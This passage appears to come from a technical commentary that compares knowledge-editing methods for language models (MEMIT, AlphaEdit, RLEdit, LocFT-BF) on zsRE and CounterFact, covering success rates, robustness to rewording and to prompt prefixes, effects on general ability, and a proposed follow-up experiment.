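| No edit | – | – | – | – | 57.3 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 25.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.7 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 65.3 | 33.2 | 57.4 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.0 |

The comparison gives LocFT-BF one advantage, because it trains on every fact several times while its rivals make the edits in sequence. To add a fact later, a user would have to train again on the accumulated set, which Yang and colleagues think takes an acceptable amount of computation. The method also scales to 100,000 zsRE edits on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, after which success was 99.8 per cent, or 57.6 per cent on reworded questions, and general ability had fallen only from 64.8 to 62.5.

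A shortcut shows up in the CounterFact test that puts an unrelated sentence or fragment before the edited prompt and leaves the prompt's own wording unchanged. In Qwen2.5 7B, LocFT-BF's success dropped from 99.7 to 11.8 per cent. A model that gives the new answer only when nothing comes before the question has tied it to an incidental cue, though Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the design of the test. Training with five random openings per fact, as MEMIT and AlphaEdit do, raised the figure to 44.9 per cent. Again, more varied data helped without a change in which weights were trained.

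Training all the weights on the original data helped with rewording too. On Llama 3, success on reworded zsRE questions was 87.6 per cent with full finetuning and 79.1 per cent with the localised version in the same software. General ability fell to 40.4 per cent with full finetuning, against 56.0. In Qwen2.5 7B, full finetuning brought a similar gain with no loss of general ability. How many of the weights training can change therefore matters for some kinds of generalization, although a stronger link between a subject's name and the new answer would also raise the score on reworded questions.

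Yang and colleagues did not test for that link. They measured whether edits succeeded, whether they held when the prompt was reworded, and general ability, using general benchmarks in place of the usual check on unrelated facts. They report no results on negated prompts, other relations of the edited subject or multi-step questions. Their training data give some reason for concern, because each fact appears as a single question and answer. A batch may include the same relation for other people, which should discourage the model from giving everyone the same answer. In CounterFact, however, a batch will rarely include another fact about the same person, so little in the loss discourages the model from answering "English" to every question about Darrieux.

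An experiment could distinguish between the remaining explanations by training LocFT-BF's single matrix once on varied documents about a CounterFact edit and once on the bare statement. If training on the documents removed the unwanted answers about the subject's other relations, the narrow data would be the cause. If those answers persisted until training could change more layers, the cause would be the restriction to a single matrix.
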